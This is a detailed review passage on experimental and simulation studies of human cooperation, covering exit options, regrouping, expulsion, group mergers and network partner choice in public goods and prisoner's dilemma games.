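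Three closely related classes of strategy dominated the population more than 96 percent of the time, although they make up less than 1 percent of all the strategies. Players who use them contribute as long as everyone does. After a defection, the whole group spends one round free riding and one round sitting out, in one order or the other, and then contributes again. When Chen and colleagues removed these strategies from the simulation, cooperation fell to 71.5 percent, and removing the nearest variants as well lowered it to 40.2 percent.

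The extra round can help deter free riding in the four-player game with 20 tokens if the multiplier is lowered from 1.6 to 1.5. Full contributors then earn 30 tokens each and a lone free rider earns 42.5, so free riding once gains 12.5. If the group responds with one round in which nobody contributes, everyone earns 20 and the free rider loses only 10, which is not enough to deter it. If the group also sits out a round, the free rider loses up to another 10, depending on what a player earns by sitting out. The two rounds together deter free riding as long as that amount is no more than 27.5 tokens.

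Two rounds of free riding would work as well, but players who remember only the last round cannot tell the first of these rounds from the second. After a round in which nobody contributed, they must either start contributing again or carry on free riding. A round of sitting out looks different from a round of free riding, so it lets them make the response last longer.

This answers the objection only for groups that stay together. Much of the effect comes from repetition, since with a multiplier of 1.6 or more, the threat of one round of mutual free riding would be enough to deter free riding in the four-player game, even if nobody could sit out. Sitting out is also closer to retaliation here than to escape, and it lowers the contributors' payoffs as much as the free rider's. A free rider who could move to another group would avoid most of the loss.

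### An experiment with students

Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski looked for the cycle in an experiment with 280 biology students in 20 groups of 14 (reported in Semmann's *Human Cooperative Behavior*, 2003). In each of 57 rounds, a computer picked six members of each group. Of these six, those who abstained received 1.25 euros. Those who joined chose, without knowing how many others had joined, whether to pay 1.25 euros into a pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 3.6 and divided it among everyone who had joined.

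For the first seven rounds the students saw false results, in which most players seemed to be making the same choice. In round eight they responded largely as the model predicts. Free riding was the most common choice when most players had seemed to contribute, abstaining when most had seemed to free ride, and contributing when most had seemed to abstain. In the other 50 rounds they saw true results. When the most common choice changed from one round to the next, the change followed the predicted order significantly more often than the reverse.

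In the last 15 rounds, 32 percent of choices were to abstain, 29 percent to contribute and 39 percent to free ride. The model predicts at least 42 percent abstainers, so the students were more willing to take part than it assumes. Free riders earned 1.46 euros a round and contributors 1.32, which is not significantly more than the 1.25 for abstaining. Average earnings across all three choices were roughly 1.35 euros, compared with 3.25 if everyone had contributed. The students gained very little from the public good, much as one would expect from the objection to the model.

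The experiment is better evidence for the cycle than for the claim that abstaining keeps contributions up, because it had no condition in which everyone had to take part. Semmann instead compares the stable level of contributions with the level in other experiments, where it usually falls almost to zero, but those experiments differed in other ways too.

### Walking away from a poor group

Players who leave a group may also look for another one. In *Is cooperation viable in mobile organisms?*, Aktipis (2011) simulated a simple rule called Walk Away. A player stays in a group that provides a high enough return and otherwise wanders at random until it finds another. Aktipis first simulated the rule in pairs in 2004. Players who always cooperated but left defectors did better than every other strategy in that simulation, including tit-for-tat.

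The rule requires no memory and no information about individuals. In the four-player game with a multiplier of 1.6, each full contributor adds 8 tokens to everyone's share of the pool. A player that receives 16 tokens from the pool knows that the group contributed half of what it could have, and can leave on that basis. Players can therefore use the rule where contributions are hard to observe, provided they can observe the result.

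Walk Away produces assortment because groups with many contributors last and the others break up. In the simulations, free riders moving from place to place dominated the population at first, and stable groups of contributors later replaced them. Aktipis reports that contributors did better than free riders under most of the conditions tested, as long as they left groups in which more than half the members were free riders. According to *Is cooperation viable in mobile organisms?*, less tolerant players moved a lot early on but little in the end, presumably because they had found good groups by then.

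Sorting is harder in groups than in pairs, because a contributor needs several good partners at once. Suppose that 40 percent of the players looking for a group are contributors, that groups of four form at random, and that every group breaks up after one round unless all its members are contributors. Free riders then earn 29.6 tokens a round on average. A contributor has only a 6.4 percent chance of joining three other contributors each time it enters a new group, and it earns more than a free rider only if all-contributor groups last about 80 rounds. In Aktipis's simulations, players who left a group could join an existing one instead of forming a new one at random, which probably makes it much easier for good groups to build up.

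Mistakes make it difficult to choose a threshold. Suppose that each contributor accidentally contributes nothing in 5 percent of rounds. If players leave whenever the pool pays them less than 32 tokens, a group of four contributors breaks up after about five rounds on average. If they also accept 24 tokens, the group lasts about 70 rounds. But the pool also pays 24 tokens in a group with three contributors and a permanent free rider, so the more tolerant contributors would stay while the free rider earned 44 a round. Players could tell the two cases apart by averaging over several rounds, which requires some memory. Aktipis thinks that people probably do judge their groups over longer periods, and regards how they set their thresholds as an open question.

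High moving costs can trap contributors in poor groups. A contributor that earns 16 tokens a round in a poor group, and would earn nothing while searching, gains from leaving only if it then spends more rounds in a group of full contributors than it spent searching. But if moving costs too little, free riders lose little when others leave them, as in the simulations of pairs.

Assortment can arise even among players who do not respond to their own earnings. Joshi, Couzin and colleagues (2017), in *Mobility can promote the evolution of cooperation via emergent self-assortment dynamics*, simulated moving organisms that inherit tendencies to cooperate and to stay close to their neighbours. Cooperators sometimes evolved to stick together more than defectors did, and cooperation then spread until the defectors caught up about one generation later, so cooperation repeatedly rose and fell. In the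 runs that showed these swings, however, the benefit of cooperating was 1,000 times its cost, so even very slight assortment was enough for cooperation to spread.

### Where exit fails to help

Without assortment or repetition, an option to abstain does little if players get nothing back from their own contributions. Sasaki (2013), in *The evolution of cooperation through institutional incentives and optional participation*, analyses a game in which each contribution goes only to the other participants, so contributing is a loss in a group of any size. Random disturbances set off brief bursts of cooperation, but the population always returns to a state in which nobody takes part. The option is more useful if an institution also fines free riders. In a compulsory game, some fines are too small to guarantee cooperation, and the outcome depends on how many players cooperate at the start. Sasaki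 shows that the same fines lead to full cooperation from any starting point when players can abstain.

Exit can fail in pairs for a similar reason. Justin Yifu Lin argued in 1990 that when Chinese farmers lost the right to leave their collectives in the late 1950s, they also lost a check on free riding, which contributed to the famine that followed. Other economists dispute this explanation, but it prompted Shen, Jusup and colleagues to study a prisoner's dilemma with an exit option in *Exit rights open complex pathways to cooperation* (2020). Two cooperators earn 1 each, a player who defects on a cooperator earns between 1 and 2, and all other outcomes give 0. A player who exits earns a fixed amount. If players meet at random and only once, they all end up exiting, however small that amount is. In the game of Hauert and colleagues, abstainers eventually make contributing worthwhile because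 they leave small groups behind, which cannot happen when the group is already a pair.

Exit helps in this model if players meet repeatedly or know each other's reputations. Cooperation can then sustain itself once established, and the exit option keeps the population from getting stuck in mutual defection, because players do better by leaving than by all defecting.

When players interact only with their four neighbours on a grid, the result depends heavily on the exit payoff. If defecting against a cooperator earns 1.4, defectors take over when the exit payoff is zero. When it is between 0 and about 0.49, cooperators, defectors and players who exit replace each other in cycles. Cooperators take over completely only between about 0.49 and 0.52. Above that, everyone exits, even though two cooperators would earn nearly twice as much.

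## Experiments in which people choose their groups

Economists have run experiments in which people have a say in who joins their group, unlike in the optional public goods game, where players can only decide whether to join themselves. People usually made these choices after seeing how much others contributed. Contributions were high when groups could turn free riders away, and much lower when anyone could enter any group.

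### Ranking possible partners

In *Voluntary Association in Public Goods Experiments*, Page, Putterman and Unel (2005) had 16 people at a time play 20 rounds in groups of four. In each round everyone received 10 experimental dollars, worth 7 US cents each. Every dollar in the pool paid each group member 0.4 experimental dollars, as in the Zurich game.

In the regrouping treatment, people chose new partners after rounds 3, 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18. Each person saw the average contribution of each of the other 15 and could rank them from 1 (most wanted) to 15, with ties allowed. The first ranking cost 0.25 dollars and each further one 0.05. A complete ranking without ties cost 0.95, while someone who only wanted to separate good partners from bad ones could do so for 0.30. People who ranked nobody paid nothing. The computer then formed four new groups, one after another, from people who had ranked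 each other favourably. Free riders could put the best contributors at the top of their lists, but were unlikely to join them unless those contributors had also ranked them favourably.

In the punishment treatment, groups stayed fixed and members could pay 0.25 dollars to reduce another member's earnings by 1. Another treatment combined regrouping with punishment, and the baseline had neither. Each treatment had 64 participants.

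| | Baseline | Regrouping | Punishment | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average contribution (out of 10) | 3.8 | 7.0 | 7.1 | 8.1 |
| Average earnings per round | 12.3 | 14.1 | 12.9 | 13.8 |
| Earnings as a share of the maximum | 77% | 88% | 81% | 86% |

Regrouping raised contributions as much as punishment did, but people kept more of the gain. Before the costs of ranking and punishment, an average contribution of C gives average earnings of 10 + 0.6C. For regrouping this is 14.2, of which ranking cost people only about 0.1 a round. For punishment it is nearly 14.3, of which people lost about 1.4 by punishing and being punished. Adding punishment to regrouping raised the average contribution by 1.1, which was worth less than 0.7 in earnings, but people lost about 1.1 to costs in this combined treatment, so they earned slightly less than with regrouping alone.

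The comparison covers only 20 rounds. In Zurich, punishment was most expensive at the beginning, so a longer game might have narrowed the gap in earnings. Each treatment also had only four sessions, and the regrouping treatment provides only four fully independent observations because it mixed all 16 people in a session.

Sorting people into groups can raise average earnings in this game only if it also changes how much they contribute, because a dollar in the pool is worth the same in total no matter who receives it. If people had kept contributing 3.8 on average, regrouping would only have shifted earnings from free riders to contributors. Some people probably contributed more because they were now among other contributors, and others because they wanted to get into a better group.

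### Contributing in order to be chosen

A selfish player can profit by imitating a cooperator. A player earns 12 dollars more a round in a group whose other members contribute everything than in one whose other members contribute nothing, or 36 dollars more over three rounds. Contributing everything for three rounds costs 18 dollars. But imitation pays only if the better group contributes much more than the worse one. If its members contribute only 4 dollars more each, the gain over three rounds is 14.4 dollars, which is less than the cost. Because people saw averages over all previous rounds, a player who had contributed little at first also had to contribute for longer to raise their average.

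Players were not regrouped again after round 18, so a selfish player had no reason to contribute in the last two rounds. A conditional cooperator, who contributes because others do, might continue. Page and colleagues compare contributions in the middle of the game with those in the last period and conclude that most participants were conditional cooperators and a minority cared only about money. The inference is reasonable but not exact, because a conditional cooperator who expects others to stop contributing may stop too.

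The good result depends on that majority, or at least on people believing it exists. If all players are selfish and know that the others are too, nobody contributes after the last regrouping. It then doesn't matter who is in the final groups, so in theory cooperation unravels back to the first round, as it does in games with punishment. Charness and Yang (2008) note in *Endogenous Group Formation and Public Goods Provision* that the same prediction holds for nearly all such experiments with a known last round, and that cooperation could be an equilibrium if the game ended at random.

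### When anyone can enter

In *Mobility and Cooperation*, Ehrhart and Keser (1999) let people join any group without its consent. They divided 90 students in Karlsruhe into ten populations of nine, each of which began as three groups of three and played for 30 rounds. From the second round on, a player could stay, switch to another group or start a new one. Moving cost 5 units, equal in value to half of the 10 tokens each player received per round. Players could see every group's size and average contribution in all earlier rounds, but not what individuals had contributed. In a larger group, each contributed token returned less to the contributor but more to the group as a whole, so everyone would have earned most if all nine players had formed one group and contributed all their tokens.

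Contributions averaged 5.17 tokens, or 52 percent, with a slight downward trend. Groups with high contributions attracted new members, contributions then fell, and people left. Players moved an average of 41 times per population, and no stable pattern of groups developed. Players started 32 new groups, and in 21 of these the founder contributed everything while still alone, although this benefited nobody. Ehrhart and Keser interpret this as a signal to other cooperators, though free riders could see it too.

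High and low contributors moved about equally often, but at different times. High contributors tended to leave larger groups (a rank correlation of 0.42 between contributions and the size of the group left) and join smaller ones (−0.39). Since groups grew while they were doing well, this suggests that cooperators moved first and free riders followed. The moving fee did not prevent this pattern, because contributors had to pay it too and a free rider could earn it back quickly. If each contributed token returns 0.4 units to every member, three full contributors give a newcomer 12 units a round.

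Ehrhart and Keser had no condition without movement, so it is unclear whether free movement raised or lowered contributions in their game. A later experiment, *Mobile Social Dilemmas in an Experiment*, varied how easily people could move. Easier movement sped up the cycle of growth and decline but did not change the level of cooperation. Easy exit is therefore not enough if free riders can enter just as easily. Some groups solve this by requiring a wasteful sacrifice for entry that only contributors are willing to make. Another solution is to let people choose individual partners instead of whole groups.

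Contributors may also leave for reasons other than money. *Group formation and cooperation in social dilemmas* (Guido, Robbett and Romaniuc, 2019) describes an experiment by Robbett in which participants who benefited more from the public good than others did kept moving away from low contributors, even when the low contributors' presence did not reduce their payoffs. Crowding accounted for only about half of the moves, and an agent that cares only about its payoff would have no reason to make the other half.

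### Permission to enter and permission to leave

Ahn, Isaac and Salmon compared rules for entry and exit in two experiments, which Guido and colleagues summarise. Twelve people could move between groups over 20 rounds. Under one rule they moved freely, under another a majority of the new group had to admit them, and under a third a majority of the old group had to release them. The voters saw the mover's last five contributions. Unlike in the usual game, even a selfish player did best by contributing a little.

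In the 2008 experiment, contributions were highest when groups controlled entry. People rejected by a group raised their contributions until some group accepted them. When groups controlled exit, they tended to refuse to release their high contributors, who retaliated by contributing less, and cooperation broke down from the early rounds. The freedom to leave therefore mattered but was not enough by itself.

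Groups that controlled entry contributed more, but their members earned less on average than people did under the other two rules. The public good was worth the same to each member however many shared it, so a single group of twelve would have been best, but groups that controlled entry stayed small. In the 2009 experiment, where crowding reduced the value of large groups, control over entry raised both contributions and total earnings, and contributors no longer earned less than free riders. In a 2006 draft by the same researchers, however, average earnings in the best treatment were only 42.5 percent of what was possible, as Charness and Yang point out.

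### Expulsion

A group can also admit everyone and remove free riders later. Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2004) studied this in *Cooperation Under the Threat of Expulsion in a Public Goods Experiment*, in which 128 Brown University students played in groups of 16 for 15 periods. Each student received 10 experimental dollars a period, and each dollar contributed paid 0.2 dollars to every member. After each period except the last, members saw what everyone had contributed and could vote to expel anyone. If at least half voted against a person, that person moved permanently to a second group, where members received only 5 dollars a period and could not vote. Each person who voted for a successful expulsion paid 0.25 dollars.

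Without expulsion, contributions fell from 67 percent of the endowment in the first period to 8 percent in the last. When the same people then played with expulsion, contributions in the original group began at 83 percent and rose to almost 98 percent by period 12. Other participants played with expulsion twice. The second time, they began at about 95 percent and contributed everything in periods 10 to 13. Earnings were also higher with expulsion, even counting the expelled people.

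Groups expelled only one to four people on average. About 18 percent of votes went against people who had contributed more than average, but a majority never agreed, so none of them was expelled. Requiring a majority thus avoided the antisocial punishment that occurs when individuals can fine each other. Votes also worked as warnings, since people who received some votes, but too few to be expelled, usually contributed more in the next period.

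Contributions collapsed in the last period, when nobody could vote any more. Cinyabuguma and colleagues contrast this with the much milder decline in the regrouping experiment, and suggest that relying on threats kept people from learning to trust each other. But the games also differed in other ways. Contributing a dollar in the last period had a net cost of $0.80 in the voting experiment and $0.60 in the regrouping experiment. Regrouping had also already separated many free riders from contributors, while people who had successfully imitated cooperators in the voting experiment were still in the original group.

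Expulsion in this experiment resembled punishment more than ranking did. A larger group did not dilute the benefit each member got from a contribution, so removing anyone who contributed reduced the income of everyone who remained. Expelled members had contributed 2.82 dollars on average in their last period before expulsion. Cinyabuguma and colleagues estimate that each expulsion cost each remaining member about 2.83 dollars in future income. Expulsion could therefore raise the remaining members' income only if it made them contribute more. After an expulsion, they raised their contributions by an estimated 0.86 dollars each. With 13 other members, that is worth 2.2 dollars a period to each person, so the group would recover its loss within two periods if the increase lasted.

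In the regrouping experiment, by contrast, groups always had four members. Someone who avoided a free rider got another partner instead, and could gain even if the free rider never changed their behavior.

### Groups that merge and expel

Charness and Yang combined exit, expulsion and mergers. Nine people began in three groups of three, and each had 25 tokens per period. After every three periods, anyone could leave their group. Those who stayed could then expel a member by majority vote. After that, groups and single players could merge if at least 60 percent of each side agreed. After 15 periods, everyone received a new identity and played another 15. People could see the average contribution of each member of their own group, but only the group average for other groups. They could also see the individual average of anyone who had left or been expelled.

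In one treatment, larger groups were more productive. Each contributed token returned a total of 1.46 tokens to a group of three and 2.58 to a group of nine, although the contributor's own share fell from 0.49 to 0.29. In a second treatment, the total return stopped rising at 1.6 once a group had four members.

Excluding players who were alone and the three periods after each final vote, people contributed 90.9 percent of their tokens in the first treatment and 83.9 percent in the second. In fixed groups, contributions declined to about 20 to 30 percent. Groups grew large only when larger groups were more productive. In the second half of the first treatment, all nine people were together in 10 of 28 possible cases. With the cap this never happened, and only 43 percent of groups with four or more members stayed intact until the next vote, compared with 78 percent without it. In both treatments,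 people who contributed more tended to earn more.

People again cooperated much less at the end. In the three periods after the last vote of the second half, the share contributing nothing rose from 20 percent to 27 and then 46 percent.

Charness and Yang emphasise what they call redemption. Of 117 participants, 39 contributed little at the start and nearly everything late in the second half. They argue that groups would presumably have lost these people for good if expulsion had been permanent. But the count is based on contributions alone, so it includes people whom no group had expelled. Some may have learned how the game worked, as people also seem to have done when they played with permanent expulsion a second time.

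### Control, information and second chances

| Experiment | Who decides on membership | What people see | Way back for free riders | Average contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ehrhart and Keser | The person who moves | Group averages | Can enter any group | 52% |
| Page and colleagues | Both sides, through rankings | Everyone's individual average | New ranking every three rounds | 70% |
| Cinyabuguma and colleagues | The group, by expulsion | Everyone's individual contributions | None | 83% at first, up to 100% later |
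| Charness and Yang | The mover for exit, groups for expulsion and mergers | Individual averages within the group, group averages outside | Mergers after every three periods | 84% and 91% before the last vote |

The percentages are only roughly comparable, because the last two rows leave out the final periods and the games differ in group size and in the return on a token. Control over entry still seems to matter most. Ahn, Isaac and Salmon provide the best evidence, because they changed only the rules of movement.

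Control over entry normally requires information about the people who want to join. In *Growing Groups, Cooperation, and the Rate of Entry*, Ranehill, Schneider and Weber (2014) looked for a way to control entry without that information. They had 252 students play in sets of six. In each set, the two people who contributed most in the first period formed one group, and the other four formed another. Later the four joined the two, either all at once or one at a time over several periods. Members knew each group's average contribution but not any newcomer's record.

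Cooperation deteriorated almost immediately when all four newcomers arrived together, but lasted much longer when they arrived one by one. With gradual arrivals, the original members reduced their contributions less and the newcomers raised theirs more. In a third condition, members voted on how many people to admit. Voting also kept contributions high, but the groups stopped growing too early, and average profits were about as low as with fast growth. Newcomers who had already been admitted opposed further growth most strongly. Groups that cannot check individual records may therefore still protect cooperation by growing slowly, but they can lose the benefits of size if members decide how many people to admit.

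None of these experiments compares reversible with permanent exclusion in the same game. The second time people played with permanent expulsion, they contributed almost everything, so giving free riders a way back does not appear necessary for high contributions. A way back matters more for what happens to the people others reject.

Under permanent expulsion, members of the second group usually earned about a fifth of what people in the original group did. With a return of 0.2, even full cooperation would have been profitable only with at least six members, and the group never had that many. In the regrouping experiment, groups that formed earlier contributed more, so the last quarter of the participants ended up with the lowest contributors. They could try again three rounds later, but until then each member of a group in which nobody contributed earned 10 dollars, compared with 16 in a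 group of full contributors. When punishment was also available, people used it most in the groups with low contributions.

People left without other partners cooperated much more in the experiment with mergers. They made up many of the groups of two, yet still contributed 78 to 79 percent of their tokens. The chance of joining a better group later probably encouraged them to contribute, but they also lost less per token than they would have in a large group, because each token contributed in a pair returned 0.66 to the contributor.

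### The pooled evidence

Guido and colleagues surveyed 62 papers on group formation in public goods games, prisoner's dilemmas and games about shared resources. They pooled the original data from 12 of the papers, covering 303 groups and 1,164 people. Contributions averaged about 56 percent of the endowment in groups that people formed themselves and 60 percent in groups that the experimenter imposed, but the difference was not significant. Cooperators were also no more likely to be in a group with a cooperative majority when people chose their own groups than when the experimenter assigned them.

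Sorting may still be useful. In most of the studies with imposed groups, the experimenter put similar people together, for example by ranking them on earlier contributions. The comparison is therefore between two ways of sorting, and contributions under both were somewhat higher than is typical without sorting. The pooled data include the regrouping treatment of Page and colleagues but none of the experiments above with free entry, votes on entry, expulsion or mergers, so they provide little evidence about control over membership.

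The measure of who ended up with whom is also rather crude. Guido and colleagues count anyone who contributed more than half of the endowment in the first round as a cooperator. By that standard, 89 percent of the participants in the regrouping treatment were cooperators, and nearly every group they could have formed would have had a cooperative majority. The measure also counts selfish players who contributed in order to be chosen as cooperators.

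When people could choose between groups with and without punishment, the groups without it contributed about 35 percentage points less, after allowing for group size and other features. Free riders tended to choose those groups. Punishment had little effect in imposed groups. Initial free riders contributed more when they were in a self-formed group with punishment, which suggests that choice and punishment can complement each other in raising contributions. However, the pooled analysis does not measure earnings after the costs of punishment, and in the regrouping experiment those costs outweighed the additional contributions.

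Imposed sorting can work even for purely selfish players. Guido and colleagues describe a 2010 experiment by Gunnthorsdottir and others in which twelve people contributed, knowing that a computer would then group the four highest contributors of that round together, then the next four, and then the lowest four. Suppose each person has 10 tokens, each token contributed pays 0.5 to every group member, and ten people contribute everything while two contribute nothing. Eight contributors are in full groups and earn 20 each, while the other two share a group with the free riders and earn 10 each. Contributors don't know which group they will be in, so each can expect 18. A contributor who switched to contributing nothing would certainly be in the lowest group and earn 15. The two free riders earn 20 each, and either would expect only 18.6 from contributing everything. Nobody can therefore expect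 to earn more by changing only their own choice.

This equilibrium requires neither punishment nor repetition, and it holds even when players know which round is last. Contributions in the experiment stayed near the equilibrium level for 80 rounds. But the equilibrium depends on an outsider who measures contributions accurately and controls the groups. Nax and others later added errors to the measurement. Contributions remained close to the best possible level when the errors were small, and settled at an intermediate level even when the errors were so large that selfish players should contribute nothing.

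## Experiments in which people choose their network partners

Unlike a member of a group, a person on a network has their own set of partners and can drop one while keeping the rest.

### Cutting and adding links

For *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* (2011), Rand, Arbesman and Christakis recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and placed them in networks of about 20. At the start, a random fifth of all possible pairs were linked, so each person had about four neighbours. In each round, people chose either to cooperate with all their neighbours or to defect against all of them. Cooperating cost 50 points per neighbour and gave each neighbour 100, while defecting left everyone's points unchanged. The game continued after each round with probability 0.8, so it lasted five rounds on average.

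In the fixed condition, people kept the same neighbours throughout, and in the random condition, the computer shuffled the network. In the other two conditions, the computer picked either 10 or 30 percent of all pairs after each round. One member of each pair, chosen at random, learned what the other had just done and could cut the link between them or, if there was none, create one. The other person could not refuse. *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* (Jordan, Rand and colleagues, 2013) reports that people also saw what each neighbour had done and how many others had formed or cut links with them.

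Cooperation declined in the random, fixed and 10 percent conditions but remained high in the 30 percent condition. Rand and colleagues found that people tended to cut links with defectors and form new ones with cooperators.

Earnings here depend on how many partners a player has as well as on whether those partners cooperate. A cooperator with eight cooperating neighbours earns 400 points a round, as much as a defector with four. But a cooperator gains from additional links only if more than half of them lead to other cooperators.

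Picking 10 percent of pairs was probably too slow for games this short. When the computer picks a cooperator and a defector who have a link, the cooperator gets to decide only half the time. In a game of five rounds, picking 10 percent of pairs gives a cooperator a 19 percent chance of at least one opportunity to cut a particular link. Picking 30 percent raises the chance to 48 percent.

Cooperation does not always decline on fixed networks. *Static Network Structure Can Stabilize Human Cooperation*, a later experiment, found that cooperation on a fixed network can be stable when the ratio of benefit to cost is greater than the number of neighbours, but decays otherwise. In the 2011 experiment the ratio was 2 and people had about four neighbours, so cooperation could be expected to decline unless they could change partners.

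Some people may have cooperated to attract new partners. Jordan and colleagues reanalysed the data and concluded that defectors in the 30 percent condition were fairly likely to start cooperating whatever their neighbours did. The evidence for this is mixed, because across all rounds, defectors in that condition were more likely to start cooperating when more of their neighbours cooperated, just as on fixed networks. The conclusion therefore depends on how this relationship changed during the game.

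### Choosing whom to approach

Wang, Suri and Watts (2012), in *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating*, let people choose which links to change. Groups of 24 played for 12 rounds and could see what everyone had done in up to five previous rounds. After every one, three or six rounds, each person could make up to one, three or five changes. Each change was either cutting a link or proposing a new one, which the other person had to accept. Everyone began with five partners, either in four separate groups of six or on a random network.

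When people could change partners at least every three rounds, cooperation started higher than on fixed networks. It stayed between 80 and 100 percent while cooperation on fixed networks declined, but at the end it fell to the same low level.

Cooperation rose when people could change partners more often, though with diminishing returns. One change every three rounds (three in the whole game) was enough to raise cooperation significantly. Allowing five changes after round six and none later had no significant effect when people started in separate groups. Spreading out the opportunities may matter more than their number, because a defector no longer risks losing partners after the last one.

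Wang and colleagues measured assortment by comparing people's links with those expected if the same people had been placed on the network at random. Links between two cooperators were more common than expected for most of the game, and links between a cooperator and a defector were less common. Little of this came from cutting links, which made up only 10 percent of all changes. Cooperators mostly avoided defectors when looking for new partners, and defectors were more than twice as likely to propose links to other defectors as to cooperators. Cooperators still accepted about 40 percent of the proposals they received from defectors.

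The payoffs explain much of this tolerance. The table shows what a link is worth per round, compared with having no link.

| | 2011 experiment | 24-player game, original payoffs | 24-player game, changed payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator with a cooperator | 50 | 4 | 4 |
| Cooperator with a defector | −50 | −1 | −5 |
| Defector with a cooperator | 100 | 7 | 7 |
| Defector with a defector | 0 | 1 | −1 |
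| How likely a partner must be to cooperate for a cooperator to gain from the link | over 50% | over 20% | over 56% |

With the original payoffs, cutting a link to a defector saved a cooperator 1 point a round, while adding a link to another cooperator earned 4, so people with a limited number of changes did better by adding links than by cutting them. Even without a limit, a cooperator had reason to keep a partner who was more than 20 percent likely to cooperate in the next round. When people could make three or five changes a round, almost everyone was linked to everyone else by round four. With hardly any links left to add, people could then have used their changes to drop defectors, but cooperators who met a few defectors in later rounds started defecting too, and cooperation collapsed.

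Wang and colleagues then changed the payoffs so that a cooperator lost 5 points against a defector and two defectors lost 1 each. The share of changes that cut a link rose to 22 percent. In seven of the nine games with changeable links, more than 90 percent of people cooperated in nine of the 12 rounds. Allowing people to change all 23 possible links every round worked no better than allowing five changes. Adding the same amount to every payoff would make no difference to a selfish player on a fixed network, but it can determine whether players cut links when they are able to.

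Only 108 people took part in the 94 games, each of which had 24 players, so each person played about 21 games on average. Wang and colleagues statistically adjusted for experience, but people who had played many games may have learned to cooperate in ways that beginners would not. Only 12 of the games used the changed payoffs.

### Too little change and too much

Shirado, Fu and colleagues (2013), in *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks*, recruited 1,529 people for 90 networks and let each person play only one game. They used the payoffs of the 2011 experiment and again let people form links without the other person's consent. Each game lasted 15 rounds, but the players did not know this. The rewiring rate, the share of pairs the computer picked after each round, took nine values from 0 to 100 percent, with ten networks for each.

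About 65 percent of people cooperated in the first round. Cooperation remained fairly steady at a rewiring rate of 70 percent but clearly declined at rates of 0, 30 and 100 percent. The decline at 30 percent seems to contradict Rand and colleagues, but their games were much shorter on average, so a slow decline would have been harder to see.

At low rewiring rates, people were short of partners for much of the game, so they formed links even with defectors and became more selective only when they had enough links. The number of links leveled off in round nine at a rate of 10 percent, but in the first round at 90 or 100 percent. Cooperators at low rates gained links with defectors faster than they lost them, and many eventually stopped cooperating.

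Defection also spread more easily than cooperation. Shirado and colleagues estimate that cooperators were more likely than not to switch to defection when fewer than 42 percent of their neighbours cooperated, while defectors were more likely than not to switch to cooperation only when more than 86 percent did. Their fitted curves give a rough idea of how much assortment was needed to keep cooperation from falling. If everyone's neighbours were 65 percent cooperators, about 24 percent of cooperators and 37 percent of defectors would switch, and cooperation would fall by two to three percentage points in one round. If cooperators instead had 75 percent cooperating neighbours and defectors had 55 percent, roughly as many people would switch in each direction.

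At very high rewiring rates, defectors kept re-forming links that cooperators had cut. With a rate of 100 percent, every pair comes up after every round, and chance decides which member chooses whether they are linked. If cooperators always cut links with defectors and defectors always create links with cooperators, half of all cooperator-defector pairs are linked at any time. Shirado and colleagues found that cooperators at this rate cut many links early on but later could not keep up with the defectors who returned. Some people defected throughout, however many partners they lost.

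This explanation is incomplete. Under the same assumptions, half of the mixed pairs would eventually have a link at every rate above zero, and cooperators have the most opportunities to cut links when the rate is 100 percent. The advantage of intermediate rates must therefore come partly from how people used their opportunities. Rates between 70 and 90 percent were the only ones at which cooperators cut links with defectors faster than new ones formed. The exact position of the peak is uncertain because there were only ten networks per rate, and Shirado and colleagues put more weight on the overall shape of the curve.

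Wang and colleagues found no such peak. Shirado and colleagues think requiring consent for new links would probably have changed their own result, because defectors could not then have returned uninvited. That would fit the group experiments, in which control over entry mattered more than freedom to leave. But the two network experiments also differed in their payoffs, their players' experience and how people found new partners, so consent may not be the only reason for the contrasting results.

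### Partners one cannot drop

In the experiments above, people could change either all of their links or none. Harrell, Melamed and Simpson (2018), in *The strength of dynamic ties*, also tested networks in which people could change only some of their links. They had 334 students play on 20 networks of 12 to 24 people. Each network played 12 rounds with only fixed links, 12 with only changeable links and 12 with a mixture of the two, in random order. After every third round, people could drop one changeable link and propose a link to someone else, which formed only if that person agreed. The costs and benefits were the same as in the 2011 experiment, but people chose whether to cooperate with each partner separately, so they could defect on one without hurting the others.

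On half of the networks, people who were looking for a new partner saw how often each candidate had cooperated. Cooperation rates in the last three rounds were as follows:

| | Candidates' records hidden | Candidates' records visible |
|---|---|---|
| All links changeable | 92% | 98% |
| Some links changeable | 86% | 90% |
| All links fixed | 70% | 73% |

On the mixed networks, people cooperated in 88.5 percent of their choices involving partners they could drop and in 81.1 percent of those involving partners they could not drop. Both rates were significantly higher than on networks with only fixed links.

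The effect on fixed links was about the same when nobody could see records of past behavior, which suggests that people weren't cooperating with fixed partners mainly to build a good record for future ones. Harrell and colleagues conclude that cooperation spread from the changeable links to the fixed ones. Cooperation increased on both kinds of link after each opportunity to change partners. People who had just lost a partner also cooperated more with everyone in the next round, though not in later ones. The Harvard Crimson (2011) reported a similar reaction in the 2011 experiment, where people who had at first refused to give were twice as eager to cooperate after others excluded them.

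This result may not carry over to an agent that calculates its payoff separately for each partner. Such an agent can gain by cooperating with a fixed partner because that partner can retaliate, but this is equally true when all links are fixed. If records are hidden, a selfish agent has no obvious reason to treat fixed partners better just because it could lose other partners. The extra cooperation probably came from habit or from a general reaction to being dropped.

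### Reputation or rewiring

In the first three experiments, people knew how potential partners had behaved. This information may have sustained cooperation as much as the freedom to change partners did. In *Reputation drives cooperative behaviour and network formation in human groups*, Cuesta, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2015) argue that reputation is what really fosters cooperation. Their participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma on a network they could change. When players could see more of each other's past actions, cooperators had more links with each other and these links lasted longer. A weighted average of a player's cooperation rate and last action described their reputation well.

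The experiment is good evidence that information makes partner choice more effective, but weaker evidence that information matters more than partner choice, because people could change partners whether the records were short or long. *Reputation Effects in Social Networks Do Not Promote Cooperation* (Corten, Rosenkranz and colleagues, 2016) tested a model that relies on information spreading through dense networks rather than on partner choice. In the study, 156 people played repeated two-person games in groups of six. Those who saw the outcomes of all games in their group did not cooperate more than those who saw only their own. This suggests that records may do little for cooperation unless people can use them to find or avoid partners.

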